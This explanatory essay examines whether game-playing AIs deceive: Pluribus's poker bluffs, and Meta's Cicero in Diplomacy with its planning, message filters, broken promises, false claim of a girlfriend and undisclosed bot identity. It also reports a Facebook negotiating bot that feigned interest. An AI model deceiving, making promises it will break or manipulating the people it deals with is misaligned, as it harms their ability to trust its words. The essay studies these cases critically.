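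*Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ. Better, Actually* (Hernandez, 2019), a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes a hand from the experiments in which Pluribus raised to $250 with the ace and two of clubs. Two players called. The first three shared cards, a jack, a five and a king, gave Pluribus no pair, but it bet $800, the size of the pot. Only Linus Loeliger called. The next card was a three, and Pluribus again bet the size of the pot, $2,400. Loeliger called again. A four would have given Pluribus a straight, but the last card was an eight. It bet its remaining $6,550 into a pot of $7,200, and Loeliger folded a pair of kings, which would have won.

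The formula gives 6,550 / (7,200 + 13,100), or about 32%, for that last bet. If Pluribus bluffed at roughly that rate in such situations, calling and folding would have been about equally good for Loeliger.

### Pluribus against professionals

The main experiment put one copy of Pluribus at a table with five professionals for 10,000 hands. To encourage serious play, the organisers divided $50,000 among the professionals according to their results. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so opponents could study one another's habits, and the professionals knew which player was Pluribus. They could therefore look for its weaknesses, a chance that AlphaStar's opponents on the ladder never had. Pluribus did not adapt to their play. Jason Les, one of the thirteen professionals who took part, said in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* that he had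 tried and failed to find a way to exploit it.

Luck can easily outweigh skill over 10,000 hands. Brown and Sandholm therefore used AIVAT, a method that subtracts an estimate of how much luck contributed. If Pluribus receives excellent cards, for instance, AIVAT deducts roughly what such cards are worth on average. It can also correct for the randomness in Pluribus's own choices, because the program's probabilities are on record. The method typically cuts the variance to about a ninth, and so the standard error to a third. Without it, the standard error of 25 big blinds per thousand hands would have been about 75, and a win rate of 48 would have been very weak evidence of skill.

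Even with the correction, the evidence isn't overwhelming. If Pluribus had only been breaking even, it would have done at least this well by chance about 3% of the time (p = 0.028). That figure comes from a one-sided test, which checks only whether Pluribus was winning. A conventional 95% interval, which allows for error in both directions, would run from about −1 to 97. The estimated win rate is still impressive. Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* put it at about $480 per hundred hands, and Brown said in the article that elite professionals hope to beat weaker players by about that much.

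In a second experiment, one human faced five copies of Pluribus. The copies didn't know who they were playing, so they couldn't gang up on the human. Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias, both winners of major tournaments, played 5,000 hands each. Brown and Sandholm report that Pluribus won an average of 32 big blinds per thousand hands, with a standard error of 15 (p = 0.014). Elias lost 40 per thousand hands and Ferguson lost 25, but Ferguson's loss alone could easily have been bad luck.

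Loeliger, whom many consider the best player at this form of poker, played the same match after the paper was finished. Facebook (2019) reported that he lost at a rate of 5, with a standard error of 10, which is too uncertain to be a clear loss. *SpinGPT* (2025), a later paper on poker programs, also says that one top professional finished roughly even. Pluribus was better than most of the professionals it met, but these matches don't show that it was better than the best of them.

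During play, Pluribus ran on two ordinary processors and used less than 128 gigabytes of memory, whereas AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips to play Lee Sedol.

### What the bluff shows

Pluribus had no human games to copy, and nobody told it to bluff. The researchers chose the raise sizes it could consider, based on what earlier versions of the program had used. In the algorithm, a bluff is just a raise with a weak hand, and its regret goes up or down like that of any other action. Pluribus developed other habits through self-play too. It tried "limping", or entering a hand by just calling the big blind, and gradually gave it up, as human experts advise in most positions. But it often makes "donk bets", opening a round with a bet after only calling in the previous one, although this is conventionally considered a mistake.

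Brown's public explanations fit this account. He told Hernandez, "It's really about math," and rejected the idea that bluffing requires looking into another person's eyes. In Popular Science, he said the aim was to be unpredictable, and the reporter added that the program doesn't see a bluff as a lie. On a 2023 podcast by the AI company Imbue, Brown said the goal of the poker work was a strategy that opponents could not beat even if they knew it.

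That last remark matters for whether a bluff deceives anyone. In the worked example, the bettor could announce in advance that one bet in three would be a bluff and earn just as much. An opponent who heard this would have a true belief about the bettor's strategy and still not know whether to call or fold. A bluff of this kind depends on the opponent's uncertainty and can work without giving them a false belief. Loeliger's fold doesn't reveal whether he believed Pluribus was strong or knew it might be bluffing and judged the call too risky.

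Pluribus's estimates of how its own hand looks from outside are a rudimentary model of what an observer could infer, but they are the same whoever is watching. Pluribus does not study its opponents, so it had no information about what Loeliger in particular believed or how easily he could be frightened.

Park and colleagues nevertheless count Pluribus among the systems that have learned to deceive. They cite a video, captioned a "massive bluff" by Carnegie Mellon University, in which Pluribus makes the other players fold with a large bet that would usually signal a strong hand. They also mistakenly credit Pluribus with the first superhuman play in two-player ("heads-up") poker. Their definition of deception doesn't require a machine to have beliefs or goals, so they would not accept "it's only maths" as a defence. They worry that misleading behaviour can appear without anyone asking for it.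 Their survey also covers a negotiating program described in 2017 by Facebook, which also helped develop Pluribus. The program learned to feign interest in items it did not need so that it could later appear to compromise by giving them up. Its developers wrote that it had learned to deceive "without any explicit human design".

Brown's explanation doesn't answer this worry, and in one way it strengthens it. If bluffing comes only from calculating which plays win money, then other systems trained to get results could learn to mislead people wherever that helps them get those results. Facebook advertised the techniques as not specific to poker, and Sandholm's companies were already serving military as well as business clients, according to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*.

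But much of Pluribus's bluffing came from poker itself. The rules make bluffing profitable, every player expects it, and it was predicted with algebra before anyone ran the program. A poker program that never bluffed would have been a sign of failed training. The negotiating program is better evidence for Park and colleagues on this point, because haggling over items doesn't require feigned interest the way poker requires bluffs. How strongly a bluff supports the wider arguments about dangerous AI therefore depends on how much of it one attributes to the game.

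The one danger Brown and Sandholm identified was in releasing the program's code, because people play poker for money. They withheld it and published only an outline of the main algorithms.

Pluribus also had few ways to mislead anyone, since it could only fold, call or raise. It could not propose a deal, make a promise or explain away a broken one. Facebook acknowledged that poker gives players little opportunity to communicate or collude, and that existing self-play methods fail even in some very simple games where players have to coordinate.

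## How did Cicero turn plans into negotiation?

Diplomacy, unlike poker, depends on negotiation. Seven players, representing Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey, compete for control of Europe from 1901 onwards. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. Each player begins with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and can build more after capturing more centres. A player who controls 18 centres, a majority, wins outright.

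The game has no dice or cards. In each spring and autumn turn, the players first negotiate in private, two at a time. Then they all submit their orders at once, one for each unit. A unit can stay put, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can carry an army across water. When two sides of equal strength contest a region, neither gets in. Suppose Italy wants to move a unit from Greece into Bulgaria, where there is a single Turkish army. The attack fails on its own, but if Austria orders its army in Serbia to support the attack, Italy has two units against one and takes Bulgaria.

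Players therefore need each other to make progress, but no rule makes anyone keep an agreement. Austria may promise Italy its support and then send the army elsewhere, and Italy finds out only when everyone's orders are revealed. Players call an attack on an ally a "stab". Austria may also make a promise in good faith and then break it because its plans changed after talking with Russia.

Few games end in an outright win. When nobody wins outright, a common scoring rule splits the points in proportion to the square of the number of centres each player holds. If three survivors hold 17, 10 and 7 centres, they score 66%, 23% and 11%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each, the benchmark for all the scores below.

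### Why self-play failed with human allies

Before Cicero, researchers mostly worked on "no-press" Diplomacy, in which players cannot talk and can signal only through their moves. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) presented DipNet, a neural network trained on more than 150,000 human games, which beat earlier rule-based programs.

Two years later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA without any human games (*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, 2021). Self-play made DORA superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy with only France and Austria. In the seven-player game, its results depended on the other players. A program trained on human games did extremely badly against six copies of DORA, but a single copy of DORA struggled against six such programs.

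Bakhtin and colleagues took this as evidence that Diplomacy, like the Lemonade Stand Game, has several equilibria. DORA had learned conventions that worked among copies of itself and that no human shared. More computing power doesn't solve this. The problem is most obvious with language, because there is no reason for programs that invent their own way of communicating to arrive at English.

The same laboratory then tried to combine self-play with human habits. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes Diplodocus, a program that learned through self-play but was penalised for straying from human play. Diplodocus needed the penalty to cooperate with people, whereas DeepMind had used a similar one for AlphaStar mainly to help it discover good strategies.

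In a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, each game had one program and six humans. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, while DORA averaged 13% and came 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. The standard errors for Diplodocus were about 4 points, so the results don't prove that it was better than the best humans. Three expert players reviewed some of the games without knowing which program was which. One wrote that DORA attacked too many people at once without considering that this would turn them against it. Another liked how one version of Diplodocus signalled and supported its allies, but complained that it seemed to "reassess alliances every turn", which sometimes undid its good work. Cicero used much of Diplodocus's planning method and added conversation.

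### Following one message

The main diagram in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* shows Cicero playing Austria. Cicero has asked Italy for support into Bohemia and now has to answer Italy's request for support into Bulgaria in return.

Cicero first predicts what everyone will do, using a neural network trained to imitate players on webDiplomacy.net. Meta obtained 125,261 games from the site, about 40,000 of which included conversations, with 12.9 million messages in all. The network takes in the board, the recent orders and Cicero's conversations, and estimates how likely each player is to make each move. Cicero then narrows the huge number of possible moves to 35 for each player.

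If Cicero only imitated human players, it would be easy to deceive. In one test position, the imitation network gave England a 94% chance of shipping an army to Norway. The researchers then added a message in which Russia thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this. The network then gave the move to Belgium an 85% chance. In human games, players usually thank each other for real agreements, so the network had learned to treat thanks as a sign that the move would follow.

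Cicero corrects for this with a planning method called piKL. The method assumes that each player wants a good result but also tends to play as a human would after the same conversation. A policy is a set of probabilities, one for each available move. Player *i* looks for the policy πᵢ that maximises

Uᵢ = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · D(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of the other players, and uᵢ is the score that player *i* can expect if everyone follows these policies. The anchor τᵢ is the policy predicted by the imitation network. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. The number λ sets how much a departure costs. If Q(a) is the expected score from move *a*, the best policy gives each move a probability proportional to

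τᵢ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

In an invented example, the imitation network gives England a 90% probability of honouring a truce and a 10% probability of attacking, and an attack would raise England's expected score by 5 percentage points, or 0.05. With λ = 0.3, the probability of an attack rises only to 12%. With λ = 0.03 it rises to 37%, and with λ = 0.01 to 94%. Cicero treats each player as a possible mixture of types, with basic values of λ from 0.001 to 0.3, which allows for both people who keep their word and ruthless ones. It discounts a promise when the person who made it would gain a lot by breaking it, and it has no separate lie detector for use during play.

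Changing one player's policy changes what is best for the others, so the program repeats the calculation many times. It does this separately for each pair of Cicero and one other player, because the talks are private. France can't react to a deal between Austria and Italy it hasn't heard about. Cicero then combines the predictions and chooses a move that does well against them.

The expected scores in these calculations come from another network, which learned through self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. Those practice games included no dialogue, because generating millions of conversations would have taken too much computation. The language model learned by imitating human messages and was not rewarded for winning. Cicero's training therefore never made a lie more likely for having helped win a game, whereas Pluribus's training made profitable bluffs more likely.

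### From a plan to a sentence

Once Cicero has a plan, it chooses an intent for the message to Italy. In this system, an intent is a list of moves for the sender and the recipient. Cicero's half is the move it currently plans to make. For Italy's half, Cicero picks the move that is best for Cicero among those that Italy is reasonably likely to make and that a person might plausibly discuss at this point.

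The intent goes to a language model with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). Meta had trained the model on internet text and then on the webDiplomacy messages. The model also receives the board, the recent orders, the whole conversation and an instruction to write like a player rated in the top fifth. In the diagram, Cicero agrees to Italy's request and adds that it has ordered Serbia to support the move from Greece to Bulgaria.

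Cicero sends different messages from the same position depending on its intent. In another example, it plays England. When it plans to land an army in Belgium with French and German help, it asks France for support and Germany for help. Both requests match the planned move, but Cicero also tells Germany that France will fall now that Italy is becoming aggressive, even though it is seeking French support. When it plans to help France into Belgium, it offers France support instead.

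To find out how much the intents helped, two expert players rated messages from three versions of the language model in 126 situations.

| Version of the language model | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | Notably high quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| With the board and recent orders | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| With the intent as well | 87% | 93% | 37% |

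"High quality" here means notably better than an average human's message. The raters had co-written the paper and picked the situations because they found them interesting, but they didn't know which version had written each message. The intents mainly made messages more consistent with the plan, though about one in 14 still didn't match it.

These ratings describe messages before filtering. Cicero passes every message through 16 classifiers designed to detect nonsense. The researchers trained the classifiers to distinguish real messages from damaged copies. They made these copies by, for example, swapping Paris for Picardy or letting a weaker model fill in missing words. On a small test set, the classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense. In the league games, they rejected about half of the language model's messages.

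Another filter checks whether a message is consistent with Cicero's plan. It estimates how likely the planned move is before and after the message, and blocks the message if the move becomes clearly less likely. In a test on 1,013 messages from an early version of Cicero, experts found 20 that contradicted the plan. The filter caught 65% of these and discarded 24% of the consistent messages. Twenty examples are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely, but the filter did miss some contradictions, and Meta's researchers acknowledge that Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plan.

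The last main filter removes strategically harmful messages, because a program that always talks about its planned move will eventually tell a neighbour that it is about to attack. When the wording seems to matter, Cicero compares eight possible messages, predicts how the recipient would respond to each, and drops the three worst for its own score. Experts preferred the messages that passed this test to those that failed it 62% of the time. The filter makes Cicero more discreet and also somewhat persuasive, because it favours wording that moves the other player towards what suits Cicero. The researchers recognised that similar technology could help someone cheat a conversational partner out of money.

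### Results in the league

Cicero played its 40 league games between 19 August and 13 October 2022, against 82 people who had not been told that one of the players was a machine. These were "blitz" games, with five minutes for each round of negotiation, and ended after the game year 1908 at the latest. Over 72 hours of play, Cicero sent 5,277 messages, or about 130 a game.

Cicero's average score was 25.8%, which left its six opponents an average of 12.4%. An average player would get 14.3%, so Cicero scored about 1.8 times as much. In the full list of results, Cicero came fourth among the 46 participants who played more than once. One person averaged 35% over 11 games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, held within the league.

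The league result doesn't show how much of this success came from talking. To answer part of this question, the researchers counted the support moves between Cicero and other players that matched what the other player actually did. Cicero managed 2.6 of these per game. The orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone had spoken, would have produced 2.1, and the orders of Diplodocus, which doesn't talk, 1.6. The human players managed 3.5. Conversation helped Cicero coordinate, but it still coordinated less well than the people it was beating, which suggests that much of its advantage came from its choice of moves.

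There is good evidence that intents improved Cicero's messages, but nobody has shown that they helped it win more games. In simulated games against six programs that imitated humans, Cicero scored 32% and a version that sent no messages scored 14%. But a version without intents or filters scored 36%, and one that sent about four times as many messages as the standard version scored 50%. The imitators had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages usually cooperate, so any talkative program could exploit them, which makes these scores less informative than they look. Against six copies of Cicero, removing the intents made no measurable difference.

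### How honesty was built in, and where it stopped

The language model had to learn how messages relate to plans from human games that contained many lies. If a player had promised to support France and then attacked it, labelling the promise with the player's actual moves would have taught Cicero to lie by promising support when it planned an attack.

The researchers therefore had another model label each message with the moves it implied. They trained this model on turns that an automatic test had classed as truthful. For each turn, the test estimated how likely the next turn was to open with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn". The researchers left out the 5% of turns with the highest scores. When labelling a message, they also cut off the conversation at that point and added lines in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders. The aim was for the model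 to predict the moves under discussion, rather than moves the players might switch to later.

The finished method found the right moves for 97% of 194 messages that the researchers had labelled by hand, compared with 77% for the simplest version. Leaving out the suspicious turns accounted for the last 4 points of the improvement. The test could easily miss a lie that nobody would have complained about, but the labels only had to be good enough for the language model to learn the connection. During play, Cicero supplied the move it really planned for the current turn.

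Meta's researchers write that this choice "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate". Their reasons were at least partly practical. A system that can specify what its messages are about makes fewer mistakes, and partners can act on accurate information. They concluded that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the people it spoke to.

Cicero's design links each message to a plan only at the moment of writing. Cicero recomputes its intents every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the latest version. In one of the paper's examples, Cicero, as France, offers England a truce. If England accepts, Cicero withdraws its fleet. If England refuses and calls Cicero untrustworthy, Cicero expects an attack and moves against Edinburgh. This isn't a lie, because England rejected the truce. But Cicero's plan can also change after it talks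 to a third player, and nothing in the system makes it correct what it told the first.

Cicero's promises about later turns have even less planning behind them, because it plans only its current move. The rest of the intent comes from a network that predicts what humans would do next, so Cicero's messages about next year are based on a guess about typical play. Intents also don't cover what Cicero tells one player about another, or the reasons it gives for its moves.

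A promise does have some influence on the final move. Cicero chooses the move *a* that maximises

u(a) + 0.003 × log τ(a),

where u(a) is its expected score and τ(a) is the probability that a human would make this move after the same conversations. Suppose that a human who had made a certain promise would keep it 90% of the time and make one particular treacherous move 1% of the time. The promised move then has an advantage of 0.003 × log(0.90/0.01), or about 0.0135. If the treacherous move raises Cicero's expected score by more than 1.35 percentage points, Cicero makes it.

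The expected score doesn't fully count the damage to trust either. The network that estimates it sees the board and recent orders but no messages, so it can't distinguish an attack that broke a promise from one that didn't. The researchers list as a limitation that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect its relationships over the course of a game. Human players considering a stab have to think about who will still believe them next year, but Cicero's planning left this out. A promise to an ally affected its choice of moves only when the alternatives were nearly as good.

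## Did Cicero deceive the people it played against?

Meta's researchers described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful". Mike Lewis, one of its developers, went further, writing that it was "designed to never intentionally backstab" because its messages match the moves it plans at the time. He added that it sometimes changes its plans. The LessWrong post *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes his statement. In August 2023, after examining transcripts of Cicero's games, Park and colleagues called it "an expert liar" and gave examples of deception that Meta had not reported. The journal *Patterns* published their survey in May 2024.

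The two sides largely agree on what Cicero wrote, but they disagree about what it was planning at the time and whether a promise that was true only briefly counts as honest.

### Honesty as a way to win

Meta's team had practical reasons for wanting an honest player. Adam Lerer, another of the developers, said they had abandoned deception partly because Cicero was bad at judging how much a lie would hurt it later in the game. Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on Cicero, said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that it "performs better when it doesn't lie". To test this, Meta would have had to compare how an honest Cicero and a lying one performed against people. In a Reddit Q&A on 8 December 2022, the team said through its shared account, MetaAI_Official, that it had not tried even a version without intents against human players.

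In the same session, Alexander Miller wrote that Cicero may fail to follow through on what it has discussed but "does not intentionally lie". Goff, also posting as MetaAI_Official, added that it only ever lied by accident. He said the team could see that Cicero meant its messages when it sent them and then changed its plan. This is the best evidence for Meta's view, because the developers could look at the intents, the planned moves on which Cicero based its messages. But Goff was recalling the behavior of a system he had helped build, and he didn't say how many such cases there were.

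Lerer's reason for avoiding lies applies just as well to broken promises. Meta tried to stop Cicero from lying but let it break promises. Noam Brown said on Reddit, again through MetaAI_Official, that Cicero always tries to maximise its own score.

### The North Sea, message by message

In Park and colleagues' strongest example, Cicero played France and finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. Cicero first agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to support England if anyone attacked there. Once England trusted this promise, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack and that England was counting on French support.

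The exchange fits both a planned lie and a program that works out a new plan after every message.

| What Cicero did | If it planned the lie | If it kept changing its plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Germany to invade | It settles on the attack and sticks to it | The attack is its best plan at that moment |
| Promised England support | It wants England to leave the North Sea poorly defended | Talking to England changes the calculation, and it now plans to support England |
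| Told Germany to go ahead | It takes advantage of England's trust | Later messages change the calculation back |

Park and colleagues reject the second reading. They argue that Cicero can't simply have changed its mind, because it had already planned with Germany to betray England when it made the alliance with England. But this assumes that Cicero still held that plan when it wrote to England, which is the point in dispute and which the order of the messages can't show.

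Cicero's design makes such rapid changes possible. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* defines an intent as the moves that the two players would most likely make if nobody sent another message. Every promise Cicero made therefore had the unstated condition that no more messages would follow, but people kept writing. Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, or about 18 in each of 16 rounds of negotiation, and it recalculated its plan after each message. When two moves had nearly the same expected score, Cicero could choose between them based on the latest conversation.

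Still, Cicero's plan would have had to change twice in a short exchange, each time to suit the player it was talking to. The final message is also hard to excuse, because by then Cicero was planning to break its promise, and it told Germany about England's mistaken belief instead of correcting it. A person who did this would be deceiving England from that point on, even if the promise had been sincere when it was made.

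The promise could also have been a mistake. The filter that checked Cicero's messages against its plan was imperfect. At the error rates Meta found in testing, roughly 36 of Cicero's 5,277 league messages would have contradicted its plan, or nearly one per game. A Diplomacy expert reviewed the messages the filter blocked in five games between copies of Cicero and found no contradiction that would have helped the sender. This suggests that most contradictions were errors and not useful lies, although five games is a small sample and no humans played in them.

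Everyone's orders take effect at once, and no player can respond to an attack in the same turn, so Cicero may have been offering to help England on a later turn. If so, the promise came from Cicero's model of typical human play, and Cicero had no plan to keep or break it.

The filter that removed strategically harmful messages could have favored a misleading one even if Cicero had no plan to lie. It predicted the recipient's response assuming the recipient did not know what Cicero was going to do. If Cicero was planning to help Germany, a message that reassured England would have scored well. A promise of support should have failed the other filter, which checked for contradictions, but a vague reassurance could have passed both.

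Logs of Cicero's intents would settle most of this, because they would show what orders Cicero was planning for its own units when it wrote to England. If it was planning to support England, the promise was sincere and Cicero broke it later. If it was planning to attack, the promise was false from the start, and the scores of the other possible messages would help show whether the filter had favoured it for its effect on England. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, recorded Cicero's intents in their own games, which shows that keeping such logs is practical. Meta also published the code, so researchers could replay the position many times with the same messages and see which plans led to the promise.

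### How honest messages can add up to a betrayal

*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the writer Gwern, who argued that honesty is a property of a whole system and that "honest" components can together produce deceptive behaviour. He suspected that Cicero had learned which statements lead to profitable betrayals. The post replies that Cicero can't have learned this directly, because the language model took no part in the practice games.

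Cicero could still mislead its allies less directly, by suggesting moves that suit Cicero. Suppose that Cicero is playing France and suggests that Germany send its armies east this turn. Cicero expects a better score if the German border is empty, partly because an attack would then be easier. Next turn it recalculates, finds the border open and attacks. Cicero's suggestion left Germany exposed, although Cicero never planned a trap and never sent a message that contradicted its plan.

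People who often break promises usually come to know it, and they are being dishonest if they keep making them. Cicero doesn't estimate how likely it is to keep its promises. One reply to Gwern's argument, *There doesn’t need to be a deception module or a deception neuron*, calls the result unintentional deception and attributes it to Cicero's weak model of itself. The reply adds that Cicero would probably start to deceive on purpose if it could predict its own behaviour better, because playing Diplomacy well requires some deception. If Cicero could foresee its own betrayals, it would have to stop making certain promises or make them knowing they were false.

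### The demilitarised zone and the girlfriend

Park and colleagues' other examples are weaker evidence that Cicero planned to deceive. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to set up a demilitarised zone, an area that both sides keep their units out of, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. Cicero broke its commitment, but nothing in Park and colleagues' account suggests that it was already planning the attack when it agreed to the zone. Such agreements usually cover several turns, but Cicero planned only one turn ahead.

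In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it. This reply is weak evidence of why Cicero attacked, though Park and colleagues treat it as Cicero explaining its deception. Meta's researchers acknowledge that they had limited control over Cicero's explanations of its actions, and they trained some of the nonsense filters to catch bad justifications. The explanation might have been true, since Cicero's planner predicts what other players will do, but the language model could have written it even if it wasn't, because human players often give that excuse.

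Cicero's servers went down for ten minutes during a game, and when Cicero came back, a player asked where it had been. Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie and suggest that it may have helped Cicero by making the player trust it as a fellow human. They credit the example to Emily Dinan, one of Cicero's developers.

Meta tried to keep Cicero honest by linking its messages to its planned moves, but this did not cover small talk, such as its mention of a girlfriend. Players in the training games often chatted about their personal lives, and the developers knew that this led the language model to invent details about its own. They tried to reduce the problem by blocking about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", because they were concerned that Cicero had no information on such subjects and would make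 up whatever it wrote about them.

Cicero's answer about a girlfriend was false, and the player had every reason to believe it. But the language model was only imitating people. It probably mentioned a girlfriend because a human player might have done so after ten minutes away, and the answer happened to hide that Cicero was an AI. The case is better evidence of how little Meta's honesty training covered than of cunning.

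### Counting broken promises

A few striking examples can't show how often Cicero misled people. Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to measure this in 24 new games. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 per game. Each game had two to four humans, with copies of Cicero in the other seats. The players knew they would face a computer but not which powers it controlled. Before each round of talks, they entered the moves they planned to make. They also marked each message they sent as true, false or neutral, and each one they received as true or false.

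The 24 games produced 27,665 messages. Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats and won 20 games. If every player had been equally good, they would have won about 14.

To find broken commitments, Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a program on 8,878 hand-annotated passages to translate messages into game moves. The program counted a commitment as broken if a player offered or agreed to make a move but left it out of their final orders. This count includes sincere changes of plan, which the researchers still call deception if the player doesn't tell the other side, because the other side goes on relying on the old agreement.

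| Messages | Broken commitments | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to humans | 0.76% (53 of 6,960) | 10.9% |
| Humans to humans | 1.5% (35 of 2,276) | 21.1% |
| Humans to Cicero | 1.2% (63 of 5,151) | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% (77 of 13,319) | 7.0% |

Cicero broke commitments to people about half as often per message as people did to one another. It also persuaded them about half as often. A player counted as persuaded if they made a suggested move that they had not been planning before the talks.

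The detector was not very reliable. Only about half of the cases it flagged were real (a precision of 0.51), and it missed 29% of the real ones (a recall of 0.71). If these rates held for every group, Cicero broke about 38 commitments to humans (0.55% of messages) and humans broke about 25 to one another (1.1%), so the gap remains. But people may write in ways that are harder to translate, which could produce more false alarms, more missed cases or both.

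Cicero's rate per message also looks low partly because it sent so many messages, about 205 per seat compared with about 107 for the humans. Counting all recipients, the detector flagged almost as many broken commitments per Cicero seat (1.3) as per human seat (1.4). The rates are also shares of all messages, including greetings and gossip, rather than of promises. If people made more promises per message than Cicero did, they could have kept them just as reliably and still had a higher rate.

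The program looked only for particular moves and checked no further back than the previous message. It could not detect when a player agreed to an alliance and then ignored it. It would probably also miss a promise to stay out of a region or a false claim about a third player.

The human players, however, suspected Cicero of lying more often than they suspected each other. They marked 14.4% of its messages to them as lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages they got from other people. But they were poor at detecting lies. They admitted telling 45 lies to other humans, and the recipients caught five. They also knew that a bot was present and got better at spotting it as the game went on, so some may have distrusted Cicero because they had recognised it. The humans themselves lied more often to Cicero, marking about 5% of their messages to it as lies, compared with 2% of their messages to one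 another.

Jonathan May, a co-author of the study, gave a less flattering explanation of why Cicero seemed dishonest. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), a news release from his university, he called the amount of deception an important and difficult question, but said that what Cicero says over the course of a game is "garbage". In his view, it repeats what other Diplomacy players have said, and its messages don't reflect what it is doing. His view is compatible with the high marks for consistency that Meta's raters gave Cicero, because they judged single messages against the plan of the moment, while May was talking about whole games, in which the plan kept changing.

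Wongkamjan and colleagues also cast doubt on Park and colleagues' claim that repeated deception helped Cicero win the North Sea game. They ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which some copies could talk and others could not. The most useful form of communication gained a player about 0.2 supply centres compared with sending random messages, with an uncertainty range that includes zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Cicero seems to have won mainly through its moves. A well-timed false promise could still have mattered in a particular game, because people may be easier to mislead than copies of Cicero.

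Later research used part of Cicero to detect deception. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) presents a system that helps human players recognise offers that are too good to be true. It translates an offer into moves, then uses Cicero's estimates of the score to compare the outcomes if each side acted differently. In one example, Austria is in trouble and asks its ally Italy for help, but the proposal would let Austria take Trieste. The system passes its estimates and the conversation to a classifier that predicts whether the offer is deceptive. Such a warning could have helped England. The system couldn't show whether Cicero lied in the North Sea game, because it estimates who would gain from a broken promise, not what the sender was planning.

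### Playing people who did not know

Meta did not tell the 82 people in the league that they were playing against an AI. The website, webDiplomacy, tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some types of game include bots, but the players were not told that there was a bot in these games. They also could not see one another's usernames.

In the supplement to their paper, Meta's researchers give two reasons for not telling players about Cicero. They wanted to find out how well it could pass as human, and they expected players who knew about it to treat it differently from everyone else. In their earlier experiments without conversation, several players said they had tried to identify the bot so they could attack it. The 2024 games support this concern, since people lied more to Cicero than to one another. But this also means Cicero's league results depended partly on players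 not knowing what it was, since they might otherwise have made fewer deals with it.

Meta didn't tell players that Cicero was an AI, and it also tried to keep them from noticing. When the researchers designed the part of Cicero that decides when to send messages, one risk they considered was that an unnatural rhythm would give it away. The disguise worked, as no message during the games suggested that a player thought they were talking to an AI, and only one player mentioned a suspicion in the chat after a game.

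After the experiments, Meta told all the participants about Cicero, asked for permission to publish their conversations, and gave them a way to contact the researchers. This was a responsible way to end the study, and losing an online board game does little harm. But the players had no chance to decide beforehand whether to spend two hours negotiating with a machine. Wongkamjan and colleagues told their players in advance and obtained their consent, although this changed how people behaved.

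Meta's researchers also write in the supplement that a conversational agent may learn to manipulate the person it is talking to, nudging them towards its own objective. They say that any manipulation in Diplomacy is limited to plans in a board game, but that the same technology could be used to teach someone a skill or to cheat them out of money. They call for more research before anyone deploys it in the real world. The possible safeguards they mention include requiring bots to identify themselves in commercial and political settings. Their own bot had not identified itself, and they begin to explain why on the same page.

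The researchers' warning is sensible, but they apply it only to future uses, not to the league games, in which Cicero spent 72 hours influencing people who thought it was human.

### How deceptive was Cicero?

Cicero's opponents were certainly deceived about its identity, but Meta's researchers were responsible for that. Cicero did not choose to hide what it was, although a few of its messages, such as the one about the girlfriend, helped it pass as human.

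Cicero also clearly broke commitments to people. The best available count suggests that it did so less often per message than human players, and about as often per game. Many of the broken promises probably matched its plan when it made them.

It is less certain whether this amounts to functional deception, which Park and colleagues define without reference to what a system intends. I expect at least some of Cicero's conduct to qualify, because one of its filters favoured messages that led other players to act in its interest, and nothing made it correct a promise it no longer planned to keep. The North Sea exchange is a likely case. But Park and colleagues show only a handful of examples, and the 2024 study did not measure how often another player's false belief helped Cicero.

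Premeditated deception remains unproven. The North Sea exchange looks like it, and we would readily call it that if a human had written those messages. But Cicero routinely changed plans between messages, so the transcript is much weaker evidence of a lasting scheme than it would be for a person.

Calling Cicero an "expert liar" therefore goes too far, especially since it persuaded people half as often as human players did. Calling it "largely honest" is defensible if that means its messages usually matched the moves it was planning when it sent them. It doesn't mean that allies could rely on Cicero to keep its promises, because Meta never built it to do so.

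## Does this behaviour fit the classic arguments about dangerous AI?

The classic arguments that advanced AI would mislead people are about a machine's goals and its relationship with the people in charge of it. Beating strangers at poker tests only part of that, although one of the arguments begins with a machine that plays a game.

### From the chess robot to the treacherous turn

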